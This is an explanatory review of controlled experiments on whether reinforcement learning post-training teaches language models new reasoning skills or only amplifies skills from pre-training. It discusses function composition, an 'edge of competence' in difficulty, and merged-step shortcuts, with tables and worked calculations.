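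The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies what pre-training supplied, but it was not designed to detect other effects. Every format the researchers tracked came from the pre-training data, so they could see which format became dominant but would not have noticed a new method written in an old format.

### Two functions and their combination

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for something new that fine-tuning adds. They taught an existing language model artificial skills, namely functions that transform a string of letters. According to an independent summary with the same title (2025), training had two stages. In the first, the model saw a function's definition and practised predicting its output, learning from its own correct answers. The functions had uninformative names such as func_16, so the model had to learn what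 they did from this training.

In the second stage, the prompts no longer included the definitions. A Level 1 problem asks what one function does to a string, and a Level 2 problem applies a second function to the output of the first. The team released about 118,000 examples for the first stage and 500,000 problems at each level on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

Reinforcement learning on Level 1 problems alone did not teach the model to combine functions. Once training included Level 2 problems, the model also improved on much deeper combinations it had never practised. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct Level 2 answers did not have this effect. The new ability carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player builds an equation from given numbers, provided the model had already learned the game's basic skills.

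Yuan and colleagues argue that studies in which the base model catches up, such as *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used tasks the base model could already do. In their own experiment, the model before reinforcement learning was given many attempts, and it caught up with the trained model at Level 1 and came closer at Level 2. From Level 3 onwards, the trained model kept a large lead.

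Training could produce a lasting lead at deeper levels without teaching a new skill, by making the model more reliable at each step. Suppose a model applies each function correctly 30 per cent of the time before training and 90 per cent afterwards. At Level 2, the untrained model succeeds in 9 per cent of attempts and almost always solves a problem within 64 attempts. At Level 8, it succeeds about once in 15,000 attempts and solves only 6.5 per cent of problems within 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solves 43 per cent on the first attempt.

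The failure of Level 1 training counts against this explanation. Practice with single functions should have made each step more reliable, but it did not help with combinations. Apparently the model had to learn to pass one function's result to the next. It may not have learned this from scratch, since an existing language model has probably read plenty of nested function calls in code. The partial catch-up at Level 2 also shows that it sometimes combined two functions correctly before reinforcement learning.

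Work on mathematics supports the distinction between having skills and combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning separately on two skills often scored above 69 per cent on each, but almost always failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

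### Just beyond the range of pre-training

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all the training data and varied the difficulty of the problems, measured by the number of arithmetic operations each required. They generated word problems from networks of quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of different animals in a zoo. They pre-trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

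They then applied reinforcement learning with 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty and tested the models with up to 128 attempts per problem.

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, single-attempt accuracy rose but the share solved within 128 attempts did not, whichever range the model had trained on.
- On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the base model sometimes succeeded within 128 attempts. Training on this range raised the share solved within 128 attempts.
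- On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the base model almost never succeeded. Training on the range from 11 to 14 brought gains here as well.

Zhang and colleagues call the range from 11 to 14 operations the model's "edge of competence". The largest gain in the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was 42 per cent. They conclude that researchers who saw only amplification had used mathematics and programming problems that pre-training covered well, while those who saw new abilities had used tasks with little coverage.

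The result on familiar problems is almost unavoidable, because the base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts, leaving little room for improvement. The gains on harder problems are more informative, though they could come partly from the model performing each step more reliably, as in the calculation for Yuan's functions. On a problem with 20 steps, a modest improvement at each step greatly increases the chance of getting them all right.

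Another experiment tested how much pre-training a model needs on a new subject. In pre-training, the models saw problems of every difficulty about one subject, but only the simplest, with two operations, about another. Reinforcement learning then covered both subjects at every difficulty. When the second subject made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of pre-training, the models failed to learn its harder problems. With 1 per cent, or 100 million of the 10 billion tokens, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations. The correct solutions to harder problems often had a structure unlike those the models knew from the first subject, so the models weren't simply copying old solutions and changing the nouns.

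Zhang and colleagues also compared mid-training with reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations. To make the costs comparable, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of training tokens:

T_RL ≈ (5/3) · N · r · L

Here N is the number of samples, r is the number of attempts at each (six), and L is the length of an attempt (2,048 tokens). One sample therefore takes as much computing power as training on 20,480 tokens. On problems from the practised range, the best results came from using all the computing power for mid-training, or 80 per cent for mid-training and the rest for reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, it was better to do some mid-training first and use most of the computing power for reinforcement learning. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent.

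The budgets may not have been equal. The run without mid-training had 100 steps of 1,024 samples, or about 2.1 billion tokens by the formula, while the run with only mid-training used 1 billion. If 1,024 is the number of attempts rather than problems, the run without mid-training used about 350 million. Still, the mixed results make sense, because worked solutions teach a model to handle problems like those it reads, while its own attempts help it go beyond them.

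### Perfect skills and no combinations

Qu separated a model's basic skills from its ability to combine them, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do when they varied difficulty. The experiment used two simple operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. Operation G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each test problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G, and a program checks every intermediate string.

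Qu used three released models and controlled only what they learned about F and G, with supervised fine-tuning taking the place of pre-training. Some copies learned both operations separately, and some of these then saw 100 or 300 worked combinations. All copies went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. The table gives results for 150 new problems, and the scores after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

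| Model | Worked combinations | Single attempt, before | Within 64, before | Single attempt, after | Within 64, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
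| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% | 53.3% | 86.8% | 97.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 99.8% |

Every model in the table could perform F and G separately with near-perfect accuracy. But Qwen3-1.7B never solved a combination of the two in 64 attempts per problem, and it learned nothing from reinforcement learning. After 100 worked combinations, it sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning raised its score from 6.4 to 45.2 per cent.

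That score is only 3 points below its score within 64 attempts. After training, the model evidently solved some problems almost every time and others almost never. The figures are averages over three runs, so it is also possible that some runs succeeded and others failed.

Gemma-3-1B seems to be an exception, because it improved without any worked combinations. Qu found in its training records that, before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, it had a 64 per cent chance of failing all 9,600 attempts at the test problems. A few successes in training were apparently enough for it to start improving. But Qu looked for them only after seeing the result and gives no such count for the two Qwen models, so this explanation is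 plausible but unconfirmed.

### Three regimes and two measurements

Qu generalises from these results to three situations, or regimes, which depend on two properties of the model before reinforcement learning. Full-solution support is pass@k for the whole problem at the largest practical k. Primitive coverage is the model's success rate on the weakest of the separate skills that the solution requires:

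coverage = min(q₁, q₂, …, q_m)

Each q is the probability of performing one skill correctly when the prompt says exactly what to do. If a solution needs three skills and the model performs them correctly 99, 95 and 20 per cent of the time, its coverage is 0.2.

Coverage and support are both high in the amplification regime and both low in the acquisition-limited regime. In the composition-limited regime, coverage is high but support is low, so the model needs worked examples of combinations, easier problems or rewards for partial progress, unless it produces a few successes without them.

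A model can also have high support and low coverage, which would mean that it solves whole problems without the skills they supposedly require. Qu treats this as a sign of faulty measurement. Something close to it happened in the experiment with some models that learned only F at first and then saw G in 300 worked combinations. They almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, yet they used it correctly in some longer solutions. Reinforcement learning raised their single-attempt scores from below 1 per cent to between 17 and 40 per cent.

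Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't yet show that measured coverage predicts anything beyond what support already predicts. Of the 18 models that went into reinforcement learning, all nine that started with some success on the test problems improved. Of the nine that started with none, only Gemma improved, so support gave one wrong prediction. Coverage alone would have been wrong five times, for the two Qwen models that had both skills but didn't improve and the three models that seemed to lack G but improved anyway.

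Knowing the separate skills still helped. After training on the same 100 worked examples that combined the two operations, models that already knew both began to succeed, while models that knew only F did not. Once a model had produced some complete solutions, reinforcement learning could build on them.

### When a basic skill is missing

The acquisition-limited regime raises the question of how hard it is to add a missing skill after pre-training. *Physics of Language Models* suggests that full fine-tuning may have to run for about as long as pre-training did. This estimate is based on the same research group's earlier experiment with error correction, in which fine-tuning a small set of extra weights also failed. In another of the group's experiments, models could recall facts but struggled to classify or compare them unless they first wrote the facts down. According to the paper, fixing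 this would probably also take continued pre-training.

The paper's own experiments tested what pre-training on ordinary text gives a model. The group pre-trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. The largest runs cost about $100,000 each. One test gives the model the birth years of three people and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of one of the other people. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time.

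Most models did no better than that. The 8-billion-weight Transformers (the standard design for language models) reached about 50 per cent, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. When the input stated a person's year directly, with no unrelated text, models of every size recalled it at least 99 per cent of the time. As in Qu's experiment, the models could do a single step but not connect two.

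The paper recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pre-training, so that the network can adapt to them while it is still acquiring knowledge. This is reasonable, but the 64 runs didn't compare early with late reasoning data. They also included only base models, so they don't show how quickly fine-tuning could teach a model to answer the two-step question.

Other experiments suggest that some missing skills take less training to add than others. Qu's models learned operation G through ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues improved performance on longer problems with mid-training that was a tenth as long as pre-training. In both cases, the training built on arithmetic the models already knew. Error correction may be harder to add because a model that has seen only flawless solutions has to start treating its own text as possibly wrong. One slow case therefore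 doesn't show that every missing skill needs a second pre-training.

### Shortcuts that pre-training never contained

The strongest evidence for a new procedure comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026). They pre-trained a model on a puzzle with known rules for replacing groups of letters. For example, one rule shortens "ae" to "c", and another shortens "bc" to "a". The pre-training data contained only sequences in which each step applied one rule once. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

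The researchers made some problems too long to solve one rule at a time. The problems had five levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, a full solution fits within the limit, and each higher level adds one step to the shortest full solution. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at the lowest level, then 3, 1, 0 and 0 at the next four. After reinforcement learning on the three lowest levels, the model could reliably solve problems at the top two levels within 16 attempts.

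The model did this by merging steps. For example, it rewrote "bae" directly as "a" instead of going through "bc" first. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could confirm that these shortcuts were valid. The model first became better at applying single rules. Merged steps then became more common and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500 training iterations. By the end, most merged steps reused shortcuts the model had found earlier.

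The base model must also have skipped steps occasionally, since it solved a few problems that were too long to solve step by step. Some of its shortcuts may have been invalid, because the reward didn't check them. Reinforcement learning had to tell which departures from the rules were useful and which were mistakes, and here it did much better than supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts.

The difference lies in how the two methods use failures. Take eight attempts at one problem, of which two succeed, and suppose that an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and in five of the six failures. Supervised fine-tuning discards the failures and copies the successful attempt, including its invalid shortcut. GRPO, the method that compares attempts within a group, changes the shortcut's probability in proportion to

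(share of successes that contain it) − (share of failures that contain it)

which is 0.50 − 0.83, so the shortcut becomes less likely. This may also explain why Yuan and colleagues saw deeper combinations after reinforcement learning but not after supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers.

Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, a released model, to simplify logical circuits. After training, it solved problems within 16 attempts that it had rarely solved within 1,024 before. Its shortcuts also worked with new variable names. But nobody knows what Qwen's pre-training data included about logic, so the puzzle provides clearer evidence.

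### Where the findings agree and where they don't

Together, the controlled studies explain much of the dispute about released models. When pre-training covered a benchmark well, reinforcement learning can do little except make good answers more frequent. It can find solutions the base model would hardly ever reach when a benchmark needs longer combinations of familiar steps, but only if the practice problems are hard enough to require combining steps and easy enough for some attempts to succeed.

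Part of this explanation is true by definition. Reinforcement learning needs a successful attempt to learn from, so any gain implies that some attempt succeeded earlier. Researchers who look hard enough will find that success, as Qu did with Gemma. The discoveries are how few successes are enough and that the gains can extend to other problems the base model was never seen to solve.

That extension is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning makes nothing new possible in practice. It is still consistent with the idea that the parts of a new solution come from earlier training, because in each case the model built its new solutions from operations it had already learned.

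Studies still disagree about where the ability to combine skills comes from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those two-part chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had all the individual skills. The paper describes this as in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on two-function problems, which their model could already solve sometimes. A model that starts with chains of three to five parts may never receive a reward.

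In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had Qwen3 and Llama models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, write programs by combining functions from a fixed set. The models learned to combine functions from a handful of supervised examples that had no simpler solution, but not from ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. In the experiments with string functions, word problems and algebra chains, by contrast, reinforcement learning did extend the model's ability to longer or deeper problems than it had been trained on before. These studies differ in their tasks, models and supervised examples, and no experiment has yet varied these one at a time.
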